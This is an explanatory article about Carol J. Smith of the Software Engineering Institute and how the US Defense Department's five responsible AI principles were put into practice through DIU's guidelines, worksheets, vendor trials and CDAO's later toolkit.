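# Carol J. Smith on Putting Responsible AI into Practice in Defense and Government Programs

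## What are the Defense Department's AI principles, and what was Carol Smith's part in applying them?

Carol J. Smith researches human-machine interaction at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) in Pittsburgh. Carnegie Mellon University runs this research center for the US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. Smith studies how people use artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and how the teams that buy and build those systems can make them trustworthy. In February 2020, DoD adopted five ethical principles for AI, under which its systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. DoD uses the term "responsible AI" for designing, developing, deploying and using AI in line with those principles.

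The principles take up about half a page. Much of Smith's work since 2020 concerns how government program offices and their contractors should apply them. She co-wrote the Responsible AI Guidelines, which the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the DoD office that awards prototype contracts for commercial technology, published in November 2021.

### Smith and the Software Engineering Institute

Smith came to AI from user-experience research, in which researchers observe and question a product's users, test prototypes with them, and change the design where users struggle. Her IA Conference speaker biography, *Carol J. Smith*, dates the start of her career to 2001 and lists a master's degree in human-computer interaction from DePaul University. She has led research on ethics and on people's experience of AI systems and autonomous vehicles since 2015, according to her profile at ICSE, a software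 engineering conference. Her earlier training still shows in *Augmenting Intelligence* (Smith, 2025), a paper for Navy acquisition teams, which begins with the problem they need to solve and the people who have it before discussing which kind of AI might suit.

Software Engineering Institute (2020) introduced Smith as a senior research scientist in its Emerging Technology Center, and by January 2022 she held the same rank in the institute's AI Division. Her latest dated biography, published on April 30, 2026, in O'Hearn and Smith's *Transforming Acquisition for Speed, Agility, and Effectiveness* (2026), lists her as a principal research scientist. Three months earlier, the podcast notes for Software Engineering Institute's *AI for the Warfighter* (2026) described her as lead of human-centered research in the AI Division. Conference profiles also list her as head of the SEI's Trust Lab, but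 they are undated and neither 2026 source mentions the lab, so that title is less certain than the other two.

The SEI is a federally funded research and development center that Carnegie Mellon University runs under a long-term contract to meet the research needs of its government sponsor, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. An Air Force office administers the contract, according to the Software Engineering Institute's *Work with Us*, and a DoD sponsoring agreement within it sets the institute's mission and scope. The contract was worth up to $2.7 billion over the five-year term during which Smith worked on the DIU guidelines, according to Carnegie Mellon's *SEI Contract Renewed by Department of Defense*. Carnegie Mellon reports that DoD has since renewed it for another five years, starting July 1, 2025, with a ceiling of $1.5 billion.

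DoD pays for Smith's research on how it should handle AI, but this gives her no authority to make department policy. Smith (2022), *DoD Responsible AI (RAI) Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, is a slide deck about DoD's plan of that name. The deck carries a notice that DoD funded the material and that its contents "should not be construed as an official Government position, policy, or decision" unless "other documentation" designates the work as official. DoD therefore remains free to adopt SEI work. The deck is also marked "approved for public release", which means only that anyone may have a copy.

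Smith advises from inside the defense research system, and her institute depends on funding from the department it advises. DIU had ties to the same funder. In 2022 it represented the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering on DoD's working council for responsible AI, according to DIU's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*. These ties mean the guidance is not an outside audit, though they don't make it wrong.

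### The five principles and what they leave open

Smith reprints the official text in an appendix to her slides. Each principle is one sentence long, and what the principles require depends a good deal on how a program team interprets words such as "appropriate" and "unintended" for its own system. Some of the examples below come from Smith and her colleagues; the others are hypothetical.

Under the "Responsible" principle, DoD personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI. They cannot pass that duty to the software. The principle does not specify what level of care is appropriate, so each team must decide how much human checking a task needs and who should do it. A team that buys a tool for sorting maintenance records might reasonably let a mechanic spot-check the results. If the tool flags people for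 investigation, the team would presumably want someone to examine every case before anybody acts on it.

Under its "equitable" principle, DoD promises "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". Smith tells her audience that all systems have some bias, because people collect data and build systems for a reason, and that a bias with a purpose can be helpful. A team therefore has to decide which biases it wants before it can minimize the rest. For example, a model that predicts injuries among serving soldiers would be trained mostly on records of young, fit people, as it should be. That skew would become a defect if a clinic used the model for retirees.

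Smith also states the goal more broadly than the official text does. She wants teams to reduce bias that is "unintended, unwanted, and/or harmful". Under the narrower official wording, a team could knowingly choose a lopsided dataset because it was cheap, hurt people with the result, and still argue that the wording didn't cover the bias because it was not unintended. Her version covers that case, but it is her interpretation and does not appear in DoD's text.

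The "traceable" principle requires that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding" of the technology, how developers made it and how it operates, and that auditors can examine the methods, data sources and documentation. The team must decide who the relevant personnel are and how much each of them needs to know, since an operator in the field and an auditor at headquarters need different things. The Software Engineering Institute's *Responsible AI* (2022), a set of training slides by Alexandrea Van Deusen, Rachel Dzombak and Smith, suggests asking what metrics the developers use, where the data came from, why its creator collected it and who is ultimately responsible. The three researchers urge teams to challenge anyone who calls a system "unknowable". They recommend recording a dataset's origin and contents in a standard datasheet, and describing a trained model in a similar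 document called a model card. But they caution that transparency is not the same as trust and that more of it can add complexity, so a team can't satisfy this principle just by giving every user all the documentation.

The DoD calls a system "reliable" when it has "explicit, well-defined uses" and passes tests of safety, security and effectiveness within those uses over its whole life. The team defines those uses, and a narrower definition is easier to meet but covers fewer situations. Smith describes a computer vision system that SEI staff trained to spot tanks against green, leafy terrain. A fairly small experiment showed them that it was no use in a desert. The system would fail if its defined use were "identifies tanks". It might pass if the use were "identifies tanks in green country", but people who needed to spot tanks in a desert would have to find another system.

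The boundary can also move after testing ends. As conditions change, the data coming into a system drifts away from the data it learned from, and its results get worse. O'Hearn and Smith give this as a reason for continuous monitoring. They add that retraining takes staff and money, and that both are harder to arrange when the data is sensitive or classified. The official wording, "across their entire life-cycles", therefore commits a program to costs well after delivery without specifying how often it should retest.

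Under the "governable" principle, DoD undertakes to build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to keep "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that behave in unintended ways. Installing an off switch may be simpler than deciding which behavior is bad enough to justify using it and who on duty may do so. The principle sets no threshold for shutting a system down, and doing so has its own dangers when the system guards a computer network. In her 2025 questions for buyers, Smith addresses the engineering side of this problem by asking what safety controls keep the system from causing damage and how anyone can test them.

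### From the 2019 framework to the 2022 Pathway

Smith was working on these problems before DoD adopted its AI principles by memorandum in February 2020. In October 2019 she published *Designing Trustworthy AI*, a framework and checklist for teams whose systems will work alongside people. A month earlier, her SEI colleagues Angela Horneman, Andrew Mellinger and Ipek Ozkaya had published eleven foundational practices for AI engineering. The institute therefore had practical material to bring to the principles from the start.

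DIU started its own effort in March 2020 to build the principles into its prototype and acquisition programs. Jared Dunnmon, then technical director of DIU's AI portfolio, told Federal News Network that the principles were well thought out but that there was "a wide gap" between stating them and taking concrete action on a given program. DIU also acted because the companies it buys from wanted to know how the principles applied to their work, as Dunnmon and Smith explained in a joint statement for Emerj's *The DIU's Responsible AI Guidelines*, an article for business readers. DIU tried out its ideas on active prototype projects in areas including predictive health, underwater autonomy, predictive maintenance and supply chain analysis.

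In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, reaffirmed the five principles in a memorandum, which Inside Defense dates to May 26 and Smith to May 27. Hicks directed DoD officials to develop the tools, policies and guidance that would make AI systems comply with the principles as part of acquisition policy. *Putting Principles into Practice* (2022), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, quotes her call in the memorandum for a "trusted ecosystem" in AI. Her order applied to the whole department, but it cannot have prompted DIU's project, which had begun fourteen months earlier.

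The guidelines came out that November. They consist of questions that project teams answer in writing during planning, development and deployment. Vergun, in *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*, an article for DoD's news service, gives the release date as November 15, while Inside Defense says they were "formally published" on November 23. November 15 is the better date for their first appearance, since VentureBeat had already discussed them in *Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021) on November 19.

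DoD followed in June 2022 with its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a department-wide plan organized under six tenets. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads that work. Smith had a different role here than in the guidelines. In her slides, she explains the Pathway and describes the SEI as DoD's partner, with its AI Division supporting CDAO on several workplans. She does not present herself as an author of the plan.

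### Who wrote the DIU guidelines

DIU staff and SEI researchers wrote the guidelines together, with DIU in charge. Brookings (2022) introduced Dunnmon at a panel as the person who had led their development. VentureBeat identifies Bryce Goodman, also of DIU, as a co-author. In their statement for Emerj, Dunnmon and Smith say that members of DIU's AI portfolio drafted the guidelines "in collaboration with" SEI researchers, and that the text drew on material and comments from government, industry and academia.

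The named contributors from the SEI are Smith and Van Deusen, a design researcher in the AI Division. Software Engineering Institute (2022) wrote that they "helped" DIU develop the guidelines, while Smith is described as "a co-author" in her own biographies of 2025 and 2026. The two descriptions are compatible, and "co-author" seems fair if it isn't taken to mean "lead author".

These accounts do not show who drafted which question, so a sentence in the guidelines is weak evidence of what Smith personally thinks. Her 2019 framework and her 2025 Navy paper, which she wrote alone, are better evidence. The guidelines have more authority than either because a DoD office issued them, but they are not law. The Defense Innovation Unit classes them as program recommendations, which bind a company only where its contract requires it to follow them.

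## Why does Smith hold that principles alone are not enough?

In the January talk *Engaging with Ethics to Make Trustworthy Experiences*, Smith (2022) urges teams to agree on a shared set of ethical principles, and offers the Montréal Declaration, a Canadian list of ten that runs from well-being to sustainable development. She thinks a shared set helps people from different professions and cultures work together. But she also thinks an organization that only adopts principles still has most of the work to do.

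### Principles contain no method

In their statement for Emerj, Dunnmon and Smith concede that DoD's principles "do not prescribe a methodology or offer concrete directions". They infer that the people who develop and buy technology need practical guidelines. According to Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020), DoD's own senior technology officials told reporters at the outset, in February 2020, that much work remained on implementation.

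Smith repeated the point with two Carnegie Mellon colleagues in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022). "Adopting AI ethics is not enough", they wrote, because teams also need guidance, tools and processes for evaluating risk. They cite a 2020 review of AI ethics guidelines by Thilo Hagendorff, who found that the guidelines lacked technical detail, that little reinforced them, and that they barely influenced individual developers' decisions. A better method would supply the missing technical detail but would not fix the other two problems.

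Emelia Probasco, writing from outside the SEI, reached a similar conclusion in *A Common Language for Responsible AI* (2022), a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. She called the five principles "not sufficient" for development, acquisition and operations. She compared them with a draft list of characteristics from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Accuracy, robustness, explainability, interpretability and privacy were on NIST's list but at best implicit in DoD's guidance.

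Probasco also objected that DoD's term "reliable" covers safety, security and effectiveness, though engineers have to verify each separately. The term also leaves out steady performance over time, which is what engineers usually mean by reliability. In her example, a program correctly recognizes mobile missile carriers 99.99 percent of the time at first but later only 98 percent, mistaking the rest for civilian vehicles such as passenger buses.

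Her remedy is mostly better vocabulary, though she keeps "responsible" and "traceable" as DoD's own terms. Smith, by contrast, puts less weight on definitions. A program office could adopt every term on NIST's list and still have staff who don't know how to look for problems or don't feel free to mention them.

### Trade-offs, and permission to raise them

Smith describes a gap between "do no harm" and reality, which exists because the same feature often produces both the harm and the benefit. In her January 2022 talk, she uses the example of an imaginary product, SmartPackage, which tracks a household's online orders and sends the customer a picture when a parcel arrives. The picture shows the customer where the parcel is, but it could also show a thief. Designers can't tell from "do no harm" whether to remove the camera, restrict access to the pictures or let customers decide. Smith has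 the designers ask who can see the images and how those people use them, and she gives customers control over what the camera captures.

DoD can't take the phrase literally, since it buys some systems to harm an enemy. Smith's worked examples in these talks are civilian, so she doesn't resolve that harder case.

Smith wants teams to discuss what they value, who could be hurt, what they won't let their system do and how it shifts power, but somebody has to be willing to start that discussion. In *Implementing Responsible, Human-Centered AI*, Smith (2022) calls for "explicit permission to consider and question" the full range of a system's implications, and asks leaders to establish psychological safety, meaning that people can speak up without fear of punishment. An engineer may agree with a principle about bias and still keep quiet if raising a problem would delay delivery and annoy the boss.

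In O'Neill's *What Can Carol Smith's Ethical AI Work at the DoD Teach Us*, a podcast interview, Smith said that many people find these discussions very uncomfortable because they aren't used to them. She wanted people to persist anyway, because "if we're not asking the questions, no one else may ask them". By 2024 she was also advising organizations to reward team members for finding "ethics bugs".

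### What accuracy scores leave out

An engineer who has to make a principle concrete will probably use a number. Suppose a program searches 1,000 photographs, 50 of which contain a tank. It flags 60 photographs and is right about 40 of them, so it misses 10 tank photographs and raises 20 false alarms. Its accuracy, the share of all photographs it sorted correctly, is 97 percent. Its precision, the share of its flags that were right, is 67 percent. Its recall, the share of tank photographs it found, is 80 percent. Engineers often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, which here is about 0.73. Accuracy alone can badly mislead, because a program that never flagged anything would miss every tank and still be 95 percent accurate.

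Smith accepts that teams need such figures, along with tests of security, speed and robustness, but calls them "not adequate" in the conference keynote *Letting Go of the Numbers* (Smith, 2024). The figures for the tank program don't show whether an analyst can tell which of the 60 flags deserve a second look. In the keynote's abstract, Smith adds that when users have a problem, numbers rarely explain it fully or show how to fix it. Developers nevertheless make little effort to find out whether people consider a system helpful and trustworthy.

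Smith gives the example of an overnight flight from the United States to Rome that landed more than twenty minutes early and used less fuel. The passengers got their meal late, slept less and had an uncomfortable night. The example is a little loose, since anyone can count hours of sleep as easily as gallons of fuel. But an airline might not think to count them until somebody asks passengers about their night, and that kind of asking is what Smith means by qualitative research.

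A good score can also conceal bad reasoning. The keynote includes work led by Smith's SEI colleague Anusha Sinha on an image classifier. The classifier correctly labeled pictures of gymnasts "balance beam", but then gave the same label to a picture of a horizontal bar. In Sinha's high-stakes example, a system concludes that a woman organized a protest when its only evidence is that she was in town at the time.

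Smith wants to measure fairness, likelihood of failure, explainability, usability and usage. Several of these involve counting, and she asks people to let go of only "some of" the numbers. Her position is therefore compatible with Probasco's, who wants DoD's vocabulary to name accuracy explicitly. Probasco, too, thinks the acceptable error rate depends on the job, since a 1 percent error rate means something different in a lethal system than in a tool that recommends supplies.

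### The 2019 framework and its checklist

Smith's remedy is her 2019 framework for human-machine teaming, in which people and machines share a task and depend on each other. She was still teaching its four themes in 2022 and 2024.

A system that is "accountable to humans" leaves people in ultimate control and responsible for final decisions about anyone's life, health or reputation. The team also has to write down which tasks the system does and which a person does. For SmartPackage, that means deciding whether the customer or the software adds a new vendor.

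Being "cognizant of speculative risks and benefits" means working out how people might use the system, both well and maliciously, and planning for unwanted consequences. Smith asks who can report a problem and to whom, whether to turn the system off, and whom to notify.

The "respectful and secure" principle requires teams to collect only the personal data they need and to make the security measures understandable. An "honest and usable" system identifies itself as AI, and its makers are open about its limits and known biases. Smith tells them to "overcommunicate" about problems.

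Much of this overlaps with DoD's principles, except for privacy, which Probasco found "notably absent" from DoD's 2021 memorandum on those principles. The framework also affects a team's routine more than the principles do, because someone has to name the person to call when the system goes wrong. The themes also appear outside Smith's own talks. Robinson and Hanna (2023) use nearly the same wording in SEI slides about DoD's responsible AI toolkit and credit a 2021 SEI white paper.

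Smith intends the framework's checklist to start conversations and to help teams plan inspections and ways to limit damage. She pairs it with exercises in which participants imagine misuse and abuse, including "abusability testing", which comes from the designer Dan Brown. Participants describe a technology's benefits, then how people could misuse it, and then write a scenario in which someone does. Prompts such as a power outage, no phone signal or a hacked system help them think beyond the obvious.

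In another version, which Smith takes from Casey Fiesler, participants invent an episode of the dystopian television series *Black Mirror*. In Smith's SmartPackage episode, a product designed for one person is used in a shared household, where it starts refusing the other residents' parcels and reporting them to the shipping companies as errors. The fault comes from the designers' assumption that everyone lives alone. An accuracy test could easily miss it, because the software may correctly identify that a parcel isn't for its registered user.

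Smith also asks participants to take the perspective of people society often marginalizes, since a team may overlook harms that none of its members would suffer. In an interview for Forrester's *How To Fight Bias In Machine-Learning-Based Experiences*, she argued that teams that use their imagination early are better prepared for failures, which she assumed would happen.

### "Traceable" and "equitable" as questions

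In 2024, Smith illustrated what staff might need to understand under the "traceable" principle with a set of pictures of the spotted lanternfly, an insect whose young look quite unlike the adults. A team that wants to train a recognition program on those pictures should ask who collected them, where and why, which life stages they show, and what uses the collector recommends. If the pictures show only adults, the program will probably miss the young. The team records the answers in the datasheet, and an auditor can later check the finished program against the datasheet and the model card.

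The team also has to ask who will use the program, because a scientist and a grocer need different explanations. In training slides for the Software Engineering Institute, Smith and two colleagues ask teams to provide the rationale for a system's recommendations and to consider context and urgency when explaining them.

Probasco's paper suggests one reason for the slides' warning that transparency is not trust. She distinguishes explainability, which concerns how an algorithm works, from interpretability, which concerns what its output means for the task at hand. A junior operator under stress needs interpretability and may have no use for explainability. Extra documentation wouldn't give that operator better grounds for relying on the system. Probasco adds that somebody must decide which service members are qualified to act on its output, and by what process, which she considers mostly a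 matter of people and training.

For the "equitable" principle, "Is it biased?" is a poor question because Smith's answer is always yes. A team learns more by asking which biases it chose, which came with the data, and whom they could hurt. The team has to ask again later because some biases become apparent only during development. Probasco similarly criticizes the official wording because a program might satisfy it by minimizing bias only once, at the start. A system with a useful bias toward one region's camouflage patterns needs attention again when the military moves it to another region.

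Smith warns that deleting indicators such as gender or zip code to remove bias makes the bias harder to track, while less visible indicators remain in the data. For example, if a team removes gender from job applications, the program may still infer it from the name of a college or a sports club, and the team can no longer compare results for men and women to check for bias. Smith would have the team tell developers, purchasers and users about the bias that remains. She also notes that the risks are lower when the data contains no information about people.

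### What practitioners said about looking for hazards

Martelaro and his co-authors wanted to know whether teams actually do hazard analysis, a structured search for ways in which a system could fail or hurt someone. In fault tree analysis, one formal method for doing this, engineers start from an accident and work backward through the failures that could combine to cause it. The three researchers reviewed earlier studies and then interviewed eight people for half an hour each. Four worked in industry (including the safety lead at a large autonomous vehicle company), three were consultants, and one taught AI software engineering.

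The earlier studies suggested that professionals do hazard analysis mostly because regulators require it, and the interviews were consistent with this. Only one of the eight interviewees described a formal, tracked process at their company, and even that process was hard to keep current because the software changed constantly. Another had devised a new method and tried it at a company, which liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for its schedule. The instructor taught fault trees but saw no sign that students used them afterward.

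Some of the obstacles had little to do with method. Fear of blame had discouraged organizations from looking for hazards. One team left its designer out of the discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". Another company knew of specialized software but wouldn't pay for it and kept using spreadsheets. In contrast, one interviewee had worked for a company that paid employees a bonus if a failure they had warned about later occurred.

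Martelaro and colleagues conclude that people skip formal analysis mainly because existing processes don't suit modern development, and they propose more usable tools. Their findings seem to support Smith's argument about permission at least as well as they support that conclusion. A better tool would not remove the fear of liability or include the designer in the discussion. The researchers hope that informal activities, such as a card game called "What Could Go Wrong?", might help change a company's culture, but they had not yet tested this.

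The study is preliminary, the first of four planned phases. The researchers approached 37 people through personal contacts and referrals, and acknowledge that those who agreed to talk were probably already inclined to think about risk. If so, practice elsewhere may be worse. Two participants asked for the questions in advance to get approval to speak. None of the eight roles was in a DoD program office. Eight interviews are also too few to show how common any of these problems are.

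### Can a checklist become a slogan too?

Teams can fill in a checklist as thoughtlessly as an organization can print principles on a poster. One of the consultants complained that some companies did hazard analysis mainly to placate newer employees. Probasco warned that even the best set of terms cannot prevent disaster if people treat risk management as "simple box-checking". Madaio, Stark and colleagues explain in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* that some organizations had already written checklists because their principles were too abstract to use. Martelaro and his co-authors point out that Microsoft's fairness checklist includes envisioning harms but gives no explicit method for doing so. A tick beside that item therefore doesn't show how much thought a team gave to possible harms.

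Smith recommends that teams pair a checklist with technical ethics, meaning an agreed set of principles for technology work, and use the checklist to prompt conversation. She says the principles could be DoD's five or another set. When a checklist item prompts disagreement, the principles give people a standard to argue from.

This describes a well-run meeting well, but it doesn't ensure that one takes place. A manager who wants the checklist finished by Friday can pair it with any set of principles and still skip the discussion. Smith's answer therefore depends on her earlier demand for psychological safety, which a checklist can't supply. She also argues for the pairing without testing it. One reasonable test would be whether the discussion changed the product. For instance, a team that had imagined the SmartPackage episode should have gone back and let a household register a second person.

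## What does the guidance ask of a program team, and what happened when it was used?

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) guidelines cover planning, development and deployment, with a flowchart and a worksheet of questions for each stage. According to DIU, the vendor that builds the system, the DoD office that wants it and the DIU program manager share the job of answering the questions. The program manager is also responsible for the project's goals, schedule, money and contract. DIU offers a workshop exercise on pizza-delivery drones, but its 2021 report on the guidelines also draws on two real projects.

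One of them involved software for examining x-ray images. According to *Ethics for an Automated Army*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the guidelines helped the team realize that the software could deny critical care to patients with certain rare conditions. In a hypothetical version of the case, the software sorts a hospital's images by urgency so that radiologists read the most serious ones first.

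### Planning

The team starts by defining the task. Dunnmon told Federal News Network that a team has to state what goes into the system, what comes out, how it will measure performance and what benchmark it will use. This benchmark, or baseline, is usually the way people do the job now. For the x-ray software, it would be how quickly and accurately radiologists pick out urgent cases unaided. If they catch 97 percent of those cases, software that catches 94 percent is worse than the current practice unless it saves a great deal of time.

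The team also has to know where its data came from and why it is relevant to the task. A collection of x-rays from one military hospital might show hundreds of broken ribs but only three cases of a rare lung disease. Then the team identifies the system's users and anyone else with a stake in it. Radiologists would use the x-ray software, but patients, who probably won't be at the planning meeting, would suffer most from its mistakes.

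Harm modeling means listing who a system could hurt, how, how badly, and what would prevent it. Input's *The military assures us a lot of thought goes into building killer robots* quotes the planning question of whether the team has assessed the "likelihood and magnitude of harm". Both matter in the x-ray case. Few patients have the rare disease, so a team that ranked harms by likelihood alone would put harm to these patients near the bottom of the list. But the software might send such a patient to the back of the queue, and the delay could be fatal.

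A team may also overlook this harm because the software never touches anybody. Smith and her SEI colleague Katie Robinson later collected lists that could help a team notice such harms, in the slides for the institute's *Impact Assessment / Harms Analysis Templates* (2023). One list, from Microsoft, includes injury, infringement of human rights, damage to democratic structures and "denial of consequential services", which describes the x-ray flaw well.

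DIU also expects teams to plan for errors, and warns that their answer may need to be long. The team must also be ready to roll back to an earlier version of the system or to the old way of working. In the *Responsibility Flows Questionnaire*, part of a later DoD toolkit, CDAO asks teams what their rollback procedures are and who decides whether to roll back. The hospital could go back to reading images in order of arrival if it had kept enough radiologists.

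Any of these answers can end a project. Dunnmon said that some people looked at what it takes to maintain an AI system and told DIU they weren't sure it was worth it. DIU replied that "that may be the right answer". His co-author Bryce Goodman also conceded that the guidelines might not apply to some proposed national security systems because there is no way to deploy those systems responsibly, as VentureBeat reported.

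### Development and deployment

During development, contractors explain how they will prevent anyone from manipulating the data, assign responsibility for changes to the system's capabilities, and set out procedures for monitoring and auditing. The x-ray team responded to its discovery by testing the software on rare classes of images.

It needed a separate test because overall accuracy can be high even when the software fails on rare cases, as in the tank example. The separate test also needs plenty of images. If the team found 30 examples of the disease and the software caught every one, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. *Ethics for an Automated Army* does not include the team's results, so the case shows that the guidelines prompted a better test, but not that patients with rare conditions ended up safer.

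The second project in the 2021 report was Quantifind's software for analysts who track foreign influence operations and criminal networks. The software uses public and commercial data to map relationships between people and organizations. According to Quantifind's *New Guidelines Help Operationalize The Defense Department's "Ethical Principles for AI"*, the work showed that larger language models could improve performance but also introduce biases and irregularities, so the team had to weigh the gains against these problems. The work also showed the importance of measuring each model separately as well as the whole system. For example, one model might find names, a second might decide which names refer to the same person, and a third might link people to companies. If each is right 95 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 86 percent of the time.

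Quantifind adds that the guidelines mirrored much of what it already did. It valued the written questions mainly because they got known problems "on the table" with its government partners. Quantifind has an interest in praising a customer's process, but the remark is believable and fairly modest. The worksheets may help a careful vendor have better conversations with its government partners, even if its methods don't change much.

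During deployment, the team continually checks that its data is still valid and that the system works as planned. It also documents any harm and repeats the harm modeling. If the hospital buys a new scanner, the x-ray team can't assume that its earlier test results still hold.

DeepLearning.AI describes the stages as gates that contractors pass by satisfying DoD's principles. DIU's own 2022 review is less strict, since a successful process there means that the team has "at least" surfaced and documented its issues, but not necessarily resolved them. An x-ray team could therefore write down the flaw, complete all three worksheets and still deliver the software without fixing it. A contract may require the vendor to follow the guidelines, but vendors usually prove that they have by getting DIU to accept a completed worksheet. In practice, a project stops or changes when an official refuses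 to accept an answer, or when the partner decides that it no longer wants the system.

### What DIU learned from 11 vendors

Eleven vendors with active DIU prototypes tried the guidelines in 2022. DIU estimated that a worksheet takes roughly 2 to 6 hours, which makes 6 to 18 hours for all three, but warned that the time varies widely with a project's risk. Vendors and officials also need time to meet and review the answers. Each project had a program manager and a technical expert from DIU, plus support from a dedicated team of technical and ethical specialists. An ordinary program office might not have people to fill some of those roles. DIU had tried to keep the process light but still called the demand on staff "considerable".

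Some vendors at first gave answers too short for DIU to judge whether the program complied. DIU now advises program managers to say at the start how much detail they want and, ideally, to provide examples. A vendor can name its metrics briefly, but harm modeling may need much more explanation.

Other vendors worried about trade secrets. One was reluctant to explain how it checked for unintended bias, for fear of revealing commercially sensitive details of its algorithm. DIU resolved the concern by promising confidentiality and clarifying what it needed. It said it would ask permission before sharing anything unless the law required disclosure. It also told the vendor that source code was "neither necessary nor sufficient" to answer the question, and that a description of the metrics used in training and deployment would be enough.

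Companies were also unsure whether the guidelines were law, which they are not, and spent time going back and forth with their lawyers. Their confusion is understandable, since DeepLearning.AI's article told readers that contractors "must follow" the guidelines. Crowell & Moring's *DIU Issues Step-by-Step Guidelines for Defense Stakeholders to Responsibly Use AI* (2021) also reports that most of the AI companies DIU works with are new to federal business.

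DIU wants vendors to disclose weaknesses without fear of legal or contractual consequences, and it recommends incentives and safeguards for those that do. This may be hard to achieve, because a vendor hoping for a production contract has a strong reason to understate its problems, whatever DIU promises about the worksheet. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that a successful prototype can lead directly to such a contract without further competition.

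Two of the difficulties were beyond any single project's control. Several bodies, including the International Organization for Standardization, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and NIST, had published competing standards for responsible AI, and DoD had not told vendors which to use. DoD also had no systematic way to decide how much scrutiny a project needed. The planning worksheet includes a risk assessment, but a team reaches it only after the review has begun. A program that predicts when a truck needs new brakes could therefore begin the same review as one that sorts x-rays. DIU recommended a short screening tool that officials could use before the review.

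### Putting the work in the contract

DIU's most practical advice is about money. A vendor that learns about the worksheets only after signing a contract has to complete them within a price and schedule that didn't allow for the work. It would probably give thin answers as a result, though DIU doesn't say so.

DIU therefore wants officials to raise responsible AI in the request for proposals, the document that invites companies to bid. Bidders can then describe their approach, and those with a good one should have an advantage when officials draw up a shortlist. The statement of work, which sets out what the winning vendor will do, should include a plan with responsibilities, timelines and costs that both sides agree on before the project starts. For the x-ray software, the plan might budget for collecting enough images of rare diseases to make the test meaningful. Without that budget, the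 program manager must find the money later or accept a weaker test.

### How far to trust the results

DIU supports part of this advice by reporting a "correlation" between vendors' grasp of responsible AI and their overall performance in 2022. It suggests that officials treat a bidder's responsible AI strategy as a sign of general technical competence. But DIU gives no figures and does not explain how it measured vendors' grasp of responsible AI or their performance. With only 11 vendors, a correlation coefficient would have to be about 0.6 or higher to be statistically significant at the conventional 5 percent level. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the guidelines improved anyone's work, since good engineers may be better at answering questions about their systems.

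DIU was also assessing its own process, and it had no comparison group of similar projects that didn't use the worksheets. I still give some weight to the difficulties it reported, such as thin answers and confused lawyers, because an office promoting its own guidelines has little reason to invent problems with them.

The claims of benefit are weaker. Writing for DoD's news service in 2021, Vergun listed the guidelines' aims: to accelerate programs by clarifying goals and risks, increase confidence in AI systems, support changes in how DoD evaluates and adopts technology to avoid bad outcomes, and provoke useful conversations. In their statement for Emerj, Dunnmon and Smith present almost the same list as results, writing that the work "has accelerated programs" and "helped avoid potential bad outcomes", but they give no measurements or examples there. The x-ray case is better evidence because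 it involves a specific flaw and a specific response, though it is only one case and DIU chose it.

### The "ethics-washing" dispute

Critics also questioned whom DoD had listened to. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who had led protests against the company's military work, was by 2021 faculty director of the AI Now Institute at New York University. A spokesperson for the institute told MIT Technology Review that Whittaker had met officials only once, to raise concerns about the direction of their work. The spokesperson said that calling her a consultant "could be read as a form of ethics-washing", in which an organization uses a critic's brief involvement to suggest that its conclusions have broad support.

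In retelling this, Input wrote that DoD had named Whittaker as a consultant on the DIU guidelines. MIT Technology Review's original article places her in an earlier study by the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel that proposed the five principles. The board's *AI Principles supporting document* describes a "12-month transparent process" that included public listening and consultative sessions. Such sessions show that people had a chance to speak, but not that they agreed with the outcome or changed it. The institute's complaint is therefore about the consultation behind the principles, so it is not evidence that DIU and the SEI misrepresented Whittaker's part in the guidelines.

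DIU's answer to its critics, given by Goodman and reported by VentureBeat, was that the guidelines are no cure-all and can't offer a universally reliable way to fix biased data or a badly chosen algorithm. That is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection about Whittaker, though that objection concerned a study DIU had not run. Critics also pointed out that the guidelines don't cover autonomous weapons. A vendor could answer every question about data and harm without learning whether DoD should build such a weapon at all.

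### From worksheets to toolkits

Goodman and his colleagues gave the guidelines to other agencies, including the Department of Transportation and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Within DoD, CDAO used them in a web-based toolkit released in November 2023. ExecutiveGov's *CDAO Introduces Toolkit for AI Ethical Compliance* (2023) lists DIU's guidelines and worksheets among the toolkit's foundations. CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023) announcement still described the process as "voluntary".

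The guidance centers on an assessment called SHIELD, a sequence of six groups of activities. On the *Responsible AI Toolkit* website, CDAO instructs teams to write "statements of concern", estimate the impact and likelihood of each, and track them throughout the system's life. The x-ray team would write one about rare diseases and return to it at each stage. Johnson and Hanna (2024), in *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit*, describe other additions: a database of more than 70 tools, a chart of who does what, and a filter that shows only the most essential questions for passing from one stage to the next, though these checkpoints are still recommendations.

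CDAO addressed some of the problems raised in DIU's 2022 review. It aligned its risk guide, DAGR, with NIST's framework, which makes it clearer to vendors which standard matters. Teams are supposed to use DAGR before SHIELD, so DAGR could help sort projects by risk, although its supporting tools were still in development in 2024. CDAO also followed DIU's advice on pricing. In its *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, CDAO asks whether the team and vendor have budgeted for retraining, user training, repeated harm modeling and retirement of the system, among other things.

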